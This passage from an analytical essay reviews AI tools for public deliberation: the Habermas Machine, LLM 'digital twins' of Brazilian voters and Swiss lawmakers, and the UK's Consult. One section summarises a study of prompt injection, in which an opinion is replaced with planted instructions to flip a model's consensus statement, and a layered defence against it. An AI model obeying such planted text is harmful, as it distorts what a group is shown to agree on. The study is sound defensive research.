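Another 372 people read and rated each other's opinions without a mediator, and their groups did not converge. This suggests that mediation, not just exposure to other people's views, helps groups converge. But the mediator may not need to be an AI, since an exploratory analysis found that groups also converged in the rounds where the human mediator's statement beat the machine's.

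To measure minorities' influence, the researchers converted the opinions and statements into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, then estimated how much each side's opinions contributed to the group statement. Minorities made up 29 percent of the members on average, and their opinions had a weight of 0.29 in the first statements, which rose to 0.36 after the critiques. But when people's own views shifted, the majority side grew in more discussions (29 to 32 percent) than the minority side did (20 to 26 percent). Chooi and colleagues note that the weights are averages, so they don't guarantee influence to the minority in any particular group.

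### The virtual citizens' assembly

Most participants came from an online crowdsourcing platform. For the last experiment, the Sortition Foundation, a non-profit that recruits members for citizens' assemblies, found a group of 200 people that matched the UK population in age, gender, ethnicity, socioeconomic status and region. They met online for three weekly one-hour sessions and discussed nine questions. The sessions left out expert testimony and a fact-finding phase, which are normal parts of a citizens' assembly.

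The machine's statements won about as much support as before, and the groups converged to a similar extent. On five of the nine questions, opinions in different groups also tended to move in the same direction.

| Position | Support before | Support after |
|---|---|---|
| Try to reduce the number of people in prison | 60% | 75% |
| Make it easier for asylum seekers to enter the UK | 39% | 51% |
| Encourage national pride | 42% | 57% |
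| Raise the minimum wage | 77% | 85% |
| Reach net zero | 75% | 80% |

The evidence was firmest for prisons and asylum. Views on Brexit did not move at all.

On asylum, a minority position became a majority one after people had spent a few minutes with a company's software. A government planning to act on such a result would want to know whether the software had pushed them. The researchers checked whether groups moved further when more of the machine's statements leaned towards one side, and found no significant link. This is reassuring, but the estimate was slightly positive and too imprecise to rule out a small effect. The test also measures only which side a statement leans towards, so it would miss a statement that took a middle position but made one side's reasons sound more sensible.

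A small slant could matter more with repeated use. *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (2026) presents a mathematical model in which people exchange opinions through a biased AI system, and the bias grows as the exchange continues. The British groups had only two rounds of statements on each question, so their results could not have shown this effect.

### Successors

Much of the later work uses the idea in other settings or changes one part of the machine. *Prompt Injection Vulnerability of Consensus Generating Applications in Digital Democracy* (Gudiño, Contet and colleagues, 2025) describes a project by Konya and colleagues that used LLMs in dialogues between Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders. The project cut the time needed from months to hours and produced joint statements with 84 to 96 percent agreement. The 2026 paper by Tessler and colleagues mentions early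 success with a similar tool for Community Notes, the corrections that users of the social network X write for each other's posts.

None of this replaces a full rerun with live groups and a current model. In the original team's tests, its small prediction model did better than Gemini 1.5 Pro, a much larger Google model of the time that had no special training for the task. Training on people's real rankings evidently mattered more than size, but both models are now old, and today's may compare differently.

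A real consultation would also have to persuade people to take part. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) reports a study of 1,850 people in Germany, who were less willing to join a deliberation if AI facilitated it. The drop in willingness was largest among people sceptical of AI. If they stay away, the machine will find common ground only among people who don't mind AI, and the group may not be representative even if the invitation list matched the population.

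### Is this deliberation?

Henrik Skaug Sætra, who studies the ethics of technology, argues in BLOG@CACM's *Computation and Deliberation* that people who write alone to a machine are not deliberating. He sees deliberation as a social process in which disagreement and emotion help people understand each other's values. The experiments recorded agreement and endorsement but did not measure whether members came to trust or respect each other. Sætra also worries that people will treat the machine as neutral and examine its statements less critically.

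Suppose Ruth wants the high street closed and Piotr, who drives a delivery van, doesn't. If they talk for an hour, she may learn what a closure would do to his working day, and he may learn why she won't let her children cross the road. If they use the machine instead, both may approve a sentence about "balancing safety and access" and learn very little.

*The Deliberative Deficit* (2026) argues that high approval scores can't show whether people reasoned their way to common ground or the machine found wording that offended nobody. The paper therefore calls the result "underdetermined" without calling it wrong. It suggests using a measure such as the Deliberative Reason Index, which tests whether people who agree about the considerations on an issue also agree about what to do.

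Participants also rated a plain proposition before and after, and their ratings showed that some of them had changed their position and hadn't just approved a pleasant sentence. But in 60 percent of discussions, participants reported no change of view. In two thirds of discussions, they nevertheless chose the final group statement over their own original text as the better expression of what they now thought. They may have learned something, but a simpler explanation is that the machine writes better than most people do in five minutes.

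Some critics object to the goal of consensus itself. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) summarises Volpe's argument that Habermas never wanted deliberation to aim at consensus, and thought some consensus had to exist before the right kind of discussion could begin. The same paper cites *Towards Automating Deliberation?*, in which Palomo Hernández argues that the optimisation target, the training data and the voting rule each reflect a view of what deliberation is for.

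Tessler and colleagues answer many of these objections in their 2026 paper. They define common ground as what people will accept for the purposes of a conversation, whatever they privately believe. A good statement can therefore record that the group agrees on one point and disagrees on another. The machine's output is a proposal that people may criticise, change or reject. People may also be more candid when they write privately, with nobody judging them. Most participants felt they had influenced the outcome, and almost none felt pressured to adopt a view.

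They concede that trust, empathy and reciprocity are largely absent from the process. They say it is an open empirical question whether a group needs them to produce a good proposal, and a policy that people support in principle may still fail if those people don't trust each other. The reply is convincing for a committee that needs an agreed text by Friday, since the machine can draft one in seconds. It is weak for a town where drivers and parents have to live with a decision for ten years, because the conversation may matter more to them than the text.

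According to the reply, the method also may not work at a larger scale. Groups in the experiments had about five members, and a statement written to win the approval of thousands might be short and bland. The proposed solution is to work in layers. A thousand residents would form 100 virtual tables of ten, and the machine would write a statement for each table, combine the statements in clusters of ten, and then combine the clusters. An advantage is that people could inspect the text at every level. But if twelve wheelchair users were scattered across the 100 tables, most would be the only one at their table, and their point could be lost in any of the three rounds of compromise. The organisers could seat them together, but they would first have to know that wheelchair users were a group that mattered to the decision.

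The 2023 participants were paid for their time, and no policy depended on what they wrote. Tessler and colleagues say they don't know whether people would take part in good faith if the political stakes were real, or whether people could still trust the machine after a political fight. They also leave open who should train and run such a system.

### Why no voting rule can prevent strategic voting

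Once something depends on the result, members have a reason to misstate what they think. In the 1970s the philosopher Allan Gibbard and the economist Mark Satterthwaite independently proved that better vote counting can't remove this problem. Their theorem covers any rule that takes a ranking from each voter, allows every possible ranking and picks a single winner without using chance. If at least three options can win, there are only two possibilities:

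- One voter is a dictator, which means that her favourite among those options always wins.
- In at least one situation, some voter can get a result she prefers by submitting a false ranking.

Ruth was in such a situation. She ranked the statements B, C, D, A, and A, her last choice, won. If she had guessed how the others would vote, she could have insincerely submitted the ballot C, B, D, A. B would then have beaten C by three to two instead of four to one. The strength of the strongest chain from A to C would have dropped from four to three, the same as that of the strongest chain from C to A, and the two statements would have tied for first place. If a coin toss settled the tie, Ruth would have had an even chance of getting C, her second choice, instead of being certain to get A.

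The theorem doesn't show how often such chances arise or how easy they are to spot. Ruth needed to know roughly what was on the other four ballots, and members of a Habermas Machine group write and rank in private. In a real dispute over a high street, though, the shopkeepers' association would have a fair idea of what everyone thinks.

Gibbard's version of the theorem covers any procedure that turns people's choices into an outcome, so the problem remains whether people submit rankings, opinions or critiques. The machine's writing model samples its drafts at random, but randomness offers limited protection. Gibbard showed in 1977 that a random procedure based on rankings is safe from strategic voting only if it amounts to a lottery over rules that each either let one person decide or allow only two outcomes.

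Members could also misuse the critique stage. Minority opinions had more weight in the revised statements than in the first ones, so a member who already likes the winning statement might gain by pretending to object that it doesn't go far enough. Nobody has tested this. Tessler and colleagues acknowledge that the machine assumes sincere input and that false opinions could skew the statement. The system's complexity makes the effect of such tactics hard to predict, but they note that people who use it repeatedly may still learn to manipulate it. They call for adversarial testing and ways to detect insincere input.

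The theorem applies only when three or more options can win, which suggests a partial safeguard. In a majority vote between two options, nobody can do better than vote for the one she prefers. A council could therefore end the process with a vote to accept or reject the final statement. People could still manipulate which statement reaches that vote, but a majority that disliked it could reject it by voting honestly.

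### Planted instructions

Someone who uses prompt injection plants text in an LLM's input that the model treats as an instruction. This differs from strategic voting, in which a voter lies about what she wants. A consensus machine is an easy target for prompt injection because it has to process whatever participants write.

In a study revised in February 2026, Gudiño and colleagues tested this on opinions from the British experiments. They used 62 policy questions, each with three to six opinions. In each test they replaced one opinion with an attack, asked a model for a consensus statement and checked whether the statement still took the same side as before. They repeated this with many attacks and three small models: Llama 3.1 8B, GPT-4.1 Nano and Apertus 8B.

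All three were vulnerable, most of all when the group was evenly split. When most members were on one side, the statement usually stayed on that side. Questions about education and the environment were easier to disrupt than questions about taxes or infrastructure. The successful attacks tended to favour positions in the manifestos of the Conservatives and Reform UK over those of left-wing parties that support independence for parts of the UK, which suggests that a model's weaknesses may not be politically neutral.

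When opinions are evenly split, part of the effect may come from losing an honest opinion rather than from the planted text. Suppose two people support a proposal, two oppose it and one is unsure. If an attack replaces one of the supporters, the remaining honest opinions lean against the proposal, and a sound summary might too. The study's main comparison doesn't separate these two causes.

Gudiño and colleagues then built a defence in three layers. A detection model finds and deletes attacks, another model reduces each remaining opinion to a position and a list of reasons, and extra training teaches the model that writes the statement to follow the balance of those positions. The detector caught 99.3 percent of the attacks and flagged none of the honest opinions, though an attacker could write something designed to get past it. Detection and restructuring gave uneven results without the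 extra training. With it, the full defence stopped attacks from reversing clear majorities in nearly all cases, and most of the remaining errors were statements that became vague.

Even with the defense, the model still tended to turn an evenly split group's opinions into clear agreement or disagreement, sometimes when there was no attack. This is a serious flaw in a mediator, because divided groups are the most likely to need one.

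The study did not test the original 70-billion-parameter model or the critique stage, and no group members ranked the results. The full Habermas Machine might resist planted text better, but its elections would give only limited protection. All 64 drafts in a round are based on the same opinions, so the planted text is part of the input for every draft, and members can choose only among the drafts they see. The critique stage looks more promising, because members can object that the statement contradicts what they wrote. Gudiño and colleagues suggest an earlier check in which participants choose among summaries of the opinions before any model writes a consensus. Participants might then notice the planted text before it shaped the group's statement.

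## Brazil's digital twins: models that predict what a citizen would choose

The Habermas Machine predicts how people would rank its drafts, but the people still choose the final statement. A digital twin, which is a model built to predict what a particular person or party would choose, could make that choice for them. In a 2018 TED talk, César Hidalgo, who directs the Center for Collective Learning, proposed that every citizen could have a digital twin, an idea he called augmented democracy.

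### Voting on policies instead of programmes

An election makes people choose between bundles of policies. A Brazilian who likes one candidate's minimum wage and the other's privatisations has to choose one whole programme. Direct votes on single policies would solve this, but few people have time for hundreds of them. According to Amara's transcript of the talk, *A bold idea to replace politicians*, Hidalgo opened by saying that turnout had a median of 67 percent in the world's presidential elections over 30 years and was 24 percent in New York's latest mayoral election.

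In *Augmented Democracy*, a set of answers he published after the talk, Hidalgo adds the example of Madrid, where residents could decide online how to spend about €30 million of public money. Only a few proposals ever received more than a few dozen votes. He concludes that direct democracy fails because people run out of attention.

Under Hidalgo's design, a citizen would give her twin whatever data she chose to share, such as questionnaire answers, reading habits and purchases. The twin would combine this data with the text of a bill to predict how she would vote on it. She could correct its mistakes, withdraw her data or switch to another supplier's algorithm. The system would add up the predictions to estimate how much support the bill would have if the users voted on it directly. Hidalgo describes the system as a dial. If every twin copied the votes of its owner's elected representative,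 the results would match those of today's parliament. From there, a country could hand over as few or as many decisions to the twins as it liked. He wanted only unofficial experiments, and thought the technology was not yet good enough to make competent twins.

### The Brazilian experiment

*Large Language Models (LLMs) as Agents for Augmented Democracy* (Gudiño, Grandi and Hidalgo, 2024) tested the idea on data from Brazil's 2022 presidential election. A website called Brazucracia had shown volunteers two policy proposals at a time and asked which they preferred. Most of its 67 proposals came from the programmes of the two main candidates, Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva on the left and Jair Bolsonaro on the right. Twenty-four appeared only in Lula's programme, 21 only in Bolsonaro's and 15 in both. The other seven came from a third candidate, Ciro Gomes.

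Sixty-seven proposals make 67 × 66 / 2 = 2,211 pairs. The 267 volunteers made 8,719 choices in total, an average of about 33 each, or 1.5 percent of the pairs. Hardly anyone would judge all the rest, so it is tempting to predict those choices instead.

The test had four steps:

1. The researchers split the volunteers at random into two halves.
2. For every choice by someone in the first half, they wrote a short text that described the person (age, political leaning, education, sex, location), listed the two proposals and gave the one the person chose. They included each pair in both orders, because LLMs can favour whichever option comes first.
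3. They used these texts to fine-tune six LLMs, which means giving a finished model some extra training for a particular task. The six were LLaMA-2 7B, LLaMA-3 8B, GPT-3.5 Turbo, Mistral 7B, Falcon 7B and Gemma 7B.
4. They gave each model the descriptions of people in the second half and compared its predictions with what those people had chosen.

The models therefore had no record of any earlier choice by the people they were predicting. Each twin in this test was based only on its owner's demographic profile, so two people with the same profile got the same twin. The term "digital twin" overstates how closely these models represent individuals, and Gudiño and colleagues themselves call the representation "minimalistic".

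LLaMA-2 predicted 76.7 percent of the choices correctly, GPT-3.5 Turbo 70.4 percent, Mistral 69.4 percent and Falcon 69.3 percent. BERT, an older and smaller language model, did barely better than the 50 percent expected from random guessing.

The researchers also compared the LLMs with a "bundle rule", which predicts that a left-wing volunteer will always pick the proposal from Lula's programme and a conservative the one from Bolsonaro's. The LLMs were more accurate than the rule in 21 of 24 comparisons. When left-wing volunteers chose a Lula proposal, for example, every LLM was right at least 80 percent of the time, compared with 71 percent for the rule. The rule was more accurate in the other three comparisons, all of which involved left-wing volunteers who chose a Bolsonaro proposal. When both proposals came from the same programme, the rule could not make a prediction, and the LLMs were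 right 65 to 77 percent of the time.

This is decent evidence that the models learned something beyond party loyalty, but weaker evidence that they learned about individuals. A tougher benchmark would ignore the citizen and always pick whichever proposal was more popular in the first half. For example, many people on both sides probably care more about curbing tax evasion than about Brazil's formal adherence to an OECD recommendation on public integrity, and both were on the list. The paper doesn't include such a benchmark, so it's hard to know how much of the accuracy depends on knowing who the person is.

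### From 13 volunteers to 267

A council usually cares more about what residents want overall than about what any one resident wants. Gudiño and colleagues measured overall preference by each proposal's win rate, the share of its pairs in which people chose it. Each proposal appeared in about 260 pairs on average, and a proposal chosen in 169 of 260 pairs would have a win rate of 65 percent.

They calculated the win rates from a small random sample of volunteers, then recalculated them after adding an LLM's predictions for a fifth of the remaining volunteers. They compared each set with the win rates from all 267 volunteers using R², a statistic that reaches 100 percent when the two sets line up perfectly. A sample of 5 percent, or about 13 people, scored roughly 30 percent alone and roughly 75 percent with the predictions. When the sample included a quarter of the volunteers, the predictions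 added only 7 to 10 percentage points.

The increase from 30 to 75 is impressive, but a council that has heard from 13 people could also ask another 50, which is about how many people's answers the model was predicting.

Predictions improved the scores even more when the model was also given some of the person's earlier choices, which is closer to what Hidalgo proposed. The choice of demographic details made little difference. This fits the suspicion that the models had mostly learned which proposals were popular with everybody. But a fine-tuned GPT-3.5 did better than the same model given a summary of the programme of the person's favourite candidate, so fine-tuning taught it more than the candidate's positions.

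All of these figures concern the 267 volunteers, who leaned left and were not a representative sample of Brazilians, so the figures cannot be used to estimate what Brazilians as a whole wanted in 2022.

### Whom the models get wrong

All six LLMs predicted choices more accurately for left-wing volunteers than for centrists or conservatives, and more accurately for college-educated volunteers than for the rest. These gaps appeared even though the researchers had retrained the models on equal numbers of people from each group. Three models were also slightly more accurate for younger people. Some models were more accurate for women and others for men.

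The direction of the bias also varies across studies. Gudiño and colleagues cite work by Santurkar and colleagues in which LLMs came closest to the opinions of young, low-income moderates without a high-school education. A correction that reduces bias for one model and task could therefore increase it for another.

Uneven accuracy can reverse a vote even when average accuracy looks fine. Suppose 10,000 residents of the town have digital twins, and 5,500 of those residents want the high street closed to cars.

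| Accuracy of the twins | Predicted votes for closure | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 75% for supporters and opponents alike | 4,125 + 1,125 = 5,250 | Closure passes |
| 70% for supporters, 80% for opponents | 3,850 + 900 = 4,750 | Closure fails |

The first number in each sum represents supporters whom the twins predict correctly, and the second represents opponents whom they mistake for supporters. Average accuracy is almost the same in both rows, at 75 and 74.5 percent, so a council that buys twins based on average accuracy would not see the difference between the rows.

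The twins would not represent some groups at all. The Brazilian profiles did not include disability, so a wheelchair user in the town would get the same twin as a neighbour of the same age, sex, education and politics who can use the new crossing easily.

### Later twins, and the Swiss lawmakers

The six models are now old. Gudiño and colleagues left out GPT-4 and Claude 3, which are also long out of date, because they could not yet fine-tune them. Jairo Gudiño's doctoral thesis, *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (Gudiño-Rosero, 2026), reprints the 2024 figures without rerunning the tests on newer models. Today's models might do better on the Brazilian data, but that is a guess.

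Richer data may improve predictions less than one would hope. For *Agora*, Ravi, Gokhale and colleagues (2026) recorded voice interviews with 90 Americans about their lives and their views on two issues, the minimum wage and whether companies should hire Americans first. GPT-4.1 then read each transcript and predicted the person's position on a specific policy for each issue. Its average accuracy was 82 percent, so it got nearly one position in five wrong even though the interviewer had asked about the very issues it was predicting. That accuracy is higher than in Brazil, but the tasks differ. The project uses these predictions to teach students how to write policies that many people could accept, and an error does little harm there.

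The thesis also models politicians. Gudiño-Rosero built agents for 138 Swiss lawmakers from six parties, using their votes and speeches in parliament from 2003 to 2023. For each lawmaker, an LLM turned these records into a knowledge graph, a network that links documents, policies, votes and the groups of people a policy affects. The agent could look up this graph when explaining its lawmaker's position. The researchers supplied the lawmaker's real vote on each project, so the agent never chose how to vote.

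The agents then followed a process much like the Habermas Machine's. In each of five rounds, a mediating LLM drafted four short statements on behalf of the party, the party's agents commented on them, and the best-rated draft went into the next round. Gudiño-Rosero tested this on 12 projects that went to a popular vote between 2024 and 2026 and compared the resulting statements with the parties' own press releases. The measure was coverage, the share of a party's internal factions whose agents, on average, rated the text as mostly representing them.

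As a check, Gudiño-Rosero repeated the comparison with ratings that an LLM based directly on what the lawmakers had said about each project in parliament. The last column below shows how closely the two kinds of rating agreed on the press releases, where 1 is perfect agreement.

| Party | Projects where the AI statement covered more factions, by the agents' ratings | The same, by ratings based on speeches | Correlation between the two ratings |
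|---|---|---|---|
| Social Democrats | 10 of 12 | 7 of 9 | 0.68 |
| Greens | 9 of 12 | 7 of 8 | 0.54 |
| FDP.The Liberals | 9 of 10 | 3 of 7 | 0.43 |
| The Centre | 9 of 10 | 6 of 7 | 0.25 |
| Swiss People's Party | 7 of 11 | 5 of 8 | 0.22 |
| Evangelical People's Party | 3 of 7 | 1 of 3 | not given |

The AI statements do well in the first column, but no real lawmakers gave ratings. The agents for the Centre and the Swiss People's Party agreed only weakly with their lawmakers' own speeches, and the Liberals' result mostly disappears in the second column. The evidence is best for the two left-wing parties. Gudiño-Rosero suggests possible reasons, including that conservatives' views may be more varied and that right-leaning lawmakers may less often state in their speeches what action they want. The chapter is still under peer review.

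A press release also has a different purpose, which is to persuade voters and show party unity, so a party has reasons to leave some factions out. Gudiño-Rosero points out that a statement with high coverage can have the opposite fault, because it merges a minority's concerns into a single collective position and hides a dispute that voters might want to know about.

### The case for letting a twin vote

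Even a perfectly accurate twin can only choose among the options it gets. Brazilian volunteers could rank what Lula, Bolsonaro and Gomes had promised, and a team led by a lawyer selected and edited those promises. Someone who wanted a policy that none of the candidates had proposed could not say so. The paired comparisons also measure priorities rather than consent, because a person who dislikes both proposals still has to pick one, and the software counts that as a win. Hidalgo's twins would have to predict whether someone would say yes or no to a real bill with costs attached, which the experiment didn't test.

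Hidalgo accepts that twins would start by voting on bills that professional politicians write. He suggests that citizens could later propose bills themselves, or algorithms could look for new ones. Proposing bills would give citizens some control over the agenda, but would also require the attention that twins were supposed to save. Using algorithms to find bills would leave more of the goal-setting to software.

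A twin can also become outdated, because it learns from its owner's past choices and people change their minds when they hear an argument. In the British citizens' assembly, easier asylum won majority support only after the discussions, so twins trained the week before would have missed the change.

The reply is that twins should start a debate, not replace it. Hidalgo imagines a newspaper or university publishing how a "congress of avatars" would vote on gun law, and people arguing about the result. He also suggests that stated preferences could expire. Both ideas are sensible, but correcting a twin takes effort, and the citizens who most need to check their twins may be the ones who use them to avoid thinking about politics. Gudiño-Rosero warns of "political deskilling", in which people trust their twins and stop trying to understand what they are voting for.

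The biggest worry is that the supplier could tamper with the twins. In the first row of the town's table above, the closure passes by 5,250 votes to 4,750. Anyone who could switch 251 twins, or 2.5 percent of them, would reverse the decision, whereas a lobbyist would have to persuade 251 people to change as many real votes. A resident who noticed that her twin had voted wrongly would have no reason to suspect tampering, because twins get a quarter of their votes wrong anyway.

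Hidalgo proposes an open marketplace in which citizens would keep their data in personal stores, much as people keep email with different providers, and choose among competing algorithms. Gudiño and colleagues likewise argue that the ability to switch suppliers reduces the risk of capture, although they accept that no type of ownership is immune. They note that OpenAI did not disclose its training data and that the Falcon model depended on the government of Abu Dhabi.

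Competition would help against a supplier who cheats openly, but less against a slant in a popular underlying model, because competing twins could all be built on that model. In the thesis, Gudiño-Rosero goes further and argues that citizens should control the model, code and data behind their twins, and points to publicly backed models such as Switzerland's Apertus. If that proves too hard to govern safely, Gudiño-Rosero prefers twins of elected representatives, built from public records and used only for advice.

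Almost nobody who builds these systems wants to give them binding votes now. Gudiño and colleagues say that LLMs aren't ready for a full system, and Hidalgo's proposal depends on the results being non-binding. Withholding binding votes also avoids the difficult question of who would be responsible for a bad law. Voters can remove a representative who votes badly, but if a million twins passed the law, each owner could blame the prediction and the supplier could blame the data.

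### Would people accept it?

Most people seem to want AI to help them make decisions but don't want to delegate decisions to it. The Collective Intelligence Project, a research organisation, surveyed 1,103 people in 69 countries about AI and democracy. When asked how they would most like their community to make decisions, 49.7 percent chose an AI that helps them understand the issues while they decide, and 3.7 percent chose an AI that decides on their behalf. Only 8.4 percent chose a human who decides for them.

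Of the respondents, 36.6 percent agreed that AI could make better decisions on their behalf than elected representatives. But 65.8 percent said AI should never decide the rules everyone lives under, even if it decides more accurately than humans, so their objection is not simply doubt about what AI can do. The sample was online, and two thirds of respondents were under 35, so it probably includes a larger share of people at ease with AI than most electorates do.

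None of these questions was about a personal twin that its owner can correct. In the closest ones, which were about meetings, 26.6 percent said they would let an AI represent their arguments, and 9.5 percent said they would let it attend in their place.

Other surveys found more enthusiasm. Gudiño and colleagues cite a 2019 report in which a quarter of 2,576 Europeans favoured letting AI make important decisions about running their country. In a 2024 study they cite, more than 60 percent would approve of a system that gave politicians 75 percent of the weight and AI 25 percent. Elections have shown less support. An "AI mayor" who stood in Tama City, a suburb of Tokyo, won 4,013 votes in 2018 and 516 in 2022. Electing one AI politician is different from giving each citizen a personal twin, but these voters had something real at stake, unlike people answering a survey.

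The Collective Intelligence Project also asked what stops people from having a say in community decisions, and 48.7 percent answered that their view wouldn't change anything. Hidalgo blames low participation on a lack of time and attention. A twin could ease both problems, but a non-binding one wouldn't help people who don't participate because they expect the council to ignore them.

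## The UK's Consult: AI that reads responses to public consultations

Consult is a tool that sorts the written replies to a public consultation into themes and lists each theme with a count, so that officials can see which points people raised and how often. The Incubator for AI, a team of engineers inside the UK government, built it as part of Humphrey, a set of AI tools for civil servants. Unlike Polis and the Habermas Machine, Consult doesn't look for a position that everyone could accept.

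The UK government runs about 500 consultations a year, and analysing the replies costs an estimated £20 million in staff time, according to the UK government's *Government-built “Humphrey” AI tool reviews responses to consultation for first time*. Outside consultants can charge up to £100,000 for a single consultation, according to the Incubator for AI's *Processing consultation responses to support policymaking*. Analysts usually read a sample of replies, draw up a list of themes, then read and label every reply by hand.

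### How a reply becomes a number

The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), which was responsible for the incubator, published a technical record of the tool in May 2025. At that time Consult ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o. If the town used it on its 6,000 replies about the high street, the steps in DSIT's record would look like this:

1. The software adds background to the consultation question, so that the model knows what "the scheme" means.
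2. The model labels each reply as for or against the proposal.
3. It goes through the replies in batches, grouped by those labels, and lists the topics in each batch.
4. It merges the lists and removes duplicates, which leaves a much shorter list.
5. It rewords the topics neutrally. "The closure will kill the shops" and "the closure will save the shops" might both become "effect on local trade".
6. Officials edit the list.
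7. The model returns to every reply, ticks each theme that applies and gives a reason.

Officials have the most influence at step 6, where they see the themes with example replies and can merge, split, rename or add themes. Scottish officials who used Consult in 2025 split a theme about "all protected characteristics" into one for each characteristic, because they knew which decisions were coming. The split was sensible, but the final list of themes therefore reflects what officials need to know as well as what the public wrote.

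DSIT's record lists external supplier involvement as "No", although the model belonged to OpenAI and ran on Microsoft's cloud service. The incubator has published its own code, so outsiders can inspect the steps and instructions, but not the model that carries them out.

### The Scottish trial

Consult's first live test was a consultation on regulating non-surgical cosmetic procedures, such as lip fillers. The consultation ran from December 2024 to February 2025 and drew replies from 2,075 individuals and 132 organisations, according to the Scottish Government's *Regulation and licensing of non-surgical cosmetic procedures*. Four officials approved the themes for six open questions. Six officials then checked the themes Consult had assigned to every reply and corrected those they disagreed with.

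*Consult Evaluation* (Makinson, Lowe and colleagues, 2025) measured agreement with an F1 score, which combines the share of the reviewer's themes that Consult found and the share of Consult's themes that the reviewer accepted. If a reply mentions shops and bus routes but Consult ticks only shops, those shares are 0.5 and 1, so the score is 2 × (0.5 × 1) / (0.5 + 1), or 0.67. The average score over the Scottish replies was 0.76, and reviewers left Consult's themes unchanged for 60 percent of replies.

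The median check took 23 seconds. Officials said the tool had saved them "a heck of a lot of time", but nobody timed a fully manual analysis of the same replies. Approving the themes was slow and tiring. Makinson and colleagues, who work for the incubator, concluded that the process would not be sustainable for future consultations.

Makinson and colleagues argue that errors in individual replies matter less than the ranking of themes, because the ranking drives policy recommendations. On average, a theme moved about one place after the officials' corrections, though in four of the six questions one theme moved four or five places. In the second question, which the evaluation uses as its illustration, Consult counted 318 replies for theme A and 277 for theme B. After the corrections, A had 250 and B had 329. Makinson and colleagues describe the top three as unchanged. It did contain the same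 themes, but their order changed, so a minister who asked for the public's main concern would have been told B instead of A.

### Why the agreement figures flatter the tool

The incubator has since published larger evaluations, and the Incubator for AI's *Insights* page summarises them.

| Consultation | Size | Replies where reviewers kept Consult's themes | Time spent on checks |
|---|---|---|---|
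| Cosmetic procedures, Scotland | 2,207 respondents | 60% | 23 seconds per reply (median) |
| Water industry, England and Wales | about 50,000 replies | 64–69% | 22 hours in total |
| Disability benefits | 87,738 answers checked | 73% | 19 seconds per reply |

In all three, the reviewers saw Consult's themes before making their own decisions. A busy official is likely to leave a theme ticked if it looks plausible, so some of this agreement is probably due to automation bias.

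The water evaluation's main comparison was also flawed, because it counted Consult as agreeing with the experts if it matched either of two groups, which is easier than matching one. The UK government's *Ground-breaking use of AI saves taxpayers’ money and delivers greater government efficiency* reported that Consult agreed with one or both groups almost 83 percent of the time, while the groups agreed with each other 55 percent of the time. Consult's agreement with each group separately was 64 to 69 percent.

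Even that comparison favours Consult, because both groups started from its labels. If one group kept Consult's labels for 64 percent of replies, the other for 69 percent, and at least one of them for 83 percent, then both kept them for 64 + 69 − 83 = 50 percent. Nearly all of the 55 percent agreement between the groups therefore came from replies where neither had changed anything. Two people who edit the same draft separately will often end up closer to the draft than to each other. The same problem affects the Incubator for AI's *Consult Evaluation* (2025) of the benefits consultation, which found that Consult's labels were closer to those of its 125 reviewers than the reviewers' labels were to each other.

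An earlier and smaller test gives a better idea of Consult's accuracy. Two policy advisers each labelled 200 replies to each of three questions, and a senior colleague supplied the correct answers. DSIT reports that the AI matched the senior colleague's themes 62 percent of the time, compared with 70 to 73 percent for the advisers. On this evidence, Consult is somewhat less accurate than an experienced official, though the two advisers agreed with each other only 62 percent of the time.

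The Department for Transport developed a similar tool, the Consultation Analysis Tool (CAT), with the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for AI. The department tested CAT both with reviewers who could see its labels and against analyses by people who could not. Consult's evaluators should do the same. CAT was systematically less accurate for some demographic groups, according to Computer Weekly's *Department for Transport shows how its AI system avoids bias*, and its developers had warned that a model might do worse on slang or poor English. The incubator found no evidence of bias in the benefits consultation.

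By mid-2026, Consult had supported 38 live consultations in 10 departments, according to the UK government's roadmap for digital services. The roadmap includes a plan to open it to all central departments from 2027. Demand exceeds capacity, so new teams join a waiting list (*Consult*, 2026). The incubator's list of evaluations runs to June 2026 but includes none of Consult after September 2025, so most of the 38 consultations have no published evaluation.

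### The point that no theme covers

An agreement score can be high even when the process completely leaves out a concern that people raised. Suppose 120 of the town's 6,000 replies, or 2 percent, warn that closing the high street would stop home carers from parking near their clients, and none of the approved themes covers this. Suppose also that Consult's average score on the other 5,880 replies is 0.80.

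| What happens to the 120 replies | Average score for all 6,000 |
|---|---|
| They make only this point; reviewers tick "Other" and Consult doesn't (score 0) | 0.98 × 0.80 + 0.02 × 0 = 0.784 |
| They also mention shops; both tick shops, but only reviewers tick "Other" (score 0.67) | 0.98 × 0.80 + 0.02 × 0.67 = 0.797 |
| Consult and the reviewers both file them under "parking" (score 1) | 0.98 × 0.80 + 0.02 × 1 = 0.804 |

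The score barely changes in the first two cases. It rises in the third because Consult and the reviewers made the same mistake. The decision-maker, here the council rather than a minister, doesn't learn about the carers in any of the three cases.

Something like this happened in Scotland, where reviewers could tick "Other" for a relevant point that the list didn't cover. They used it 793 times, and Consult used it 47 times. Reviewers sometimes ticked it by mistake or to mark a negative tone, so not every use was an argument that Consult had missed. But in about a third of the cases where they added "Other", they also removed Consult's label "No Reason Given" from a response that did give a reason.

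When the officials went back to these replies, they found that Consult's long list of themes had covered most of the missing points. Consult and the officials had lost those points when they shortened the list. The officials concluded that they should have trusted the first list more and changed it less. Makinson and colleagues suggest keeping more of the long list, or labelling a small sample of replies before anyone approves the themes.

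A random check would also help if the checkers looked for points with no theme and didn't just confirm the ticks. If the town's staff read 300 of the 6,000 replies, they would almost certainly find at least one about carers. They would have only about a 46 percent chance of finding one from the twelve wheelchair users, so small groups need a separate search. Computer Weekly quotes CAT's developers as saying that human review brings the chance of finding all the "main themes" close to 100 percent. That may well be true, but it doesn't cover a point made in only 2 percent of replies, which isn't a main theme.

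Summaries can drop small themes even when the labels are right. The Independent Water Commission (2025), which the government set up to review the water industry, listed the top five themes for a question about what people wanted from the water system, and the fifth appeared in 9 percent of replies. A point made in 2 percent of replies would not have made the list, although an official could still have looked it up if it had its own theme.

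Canada's government used four language models to analyse 64,600 responses about its AI strategy, along with 32 papers from an expert committee. In *An Illusion of Consensus*, the law professor Michael Geist (2026) compared the papers with the government's summary and found that the summary had softened the experts' advice. Many experts had warned that Canada was too slow to turn research into successful companies, but the summary presented each policy area as one of several balanced priorities. The case is weak evidence about the models, because Geist used chatbots for his comparison and officials may have softened the advice themselves. It better supports publishing the original responses, since nobody could have made the comparison if the government had not published the papers.

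### Who gets a human reader

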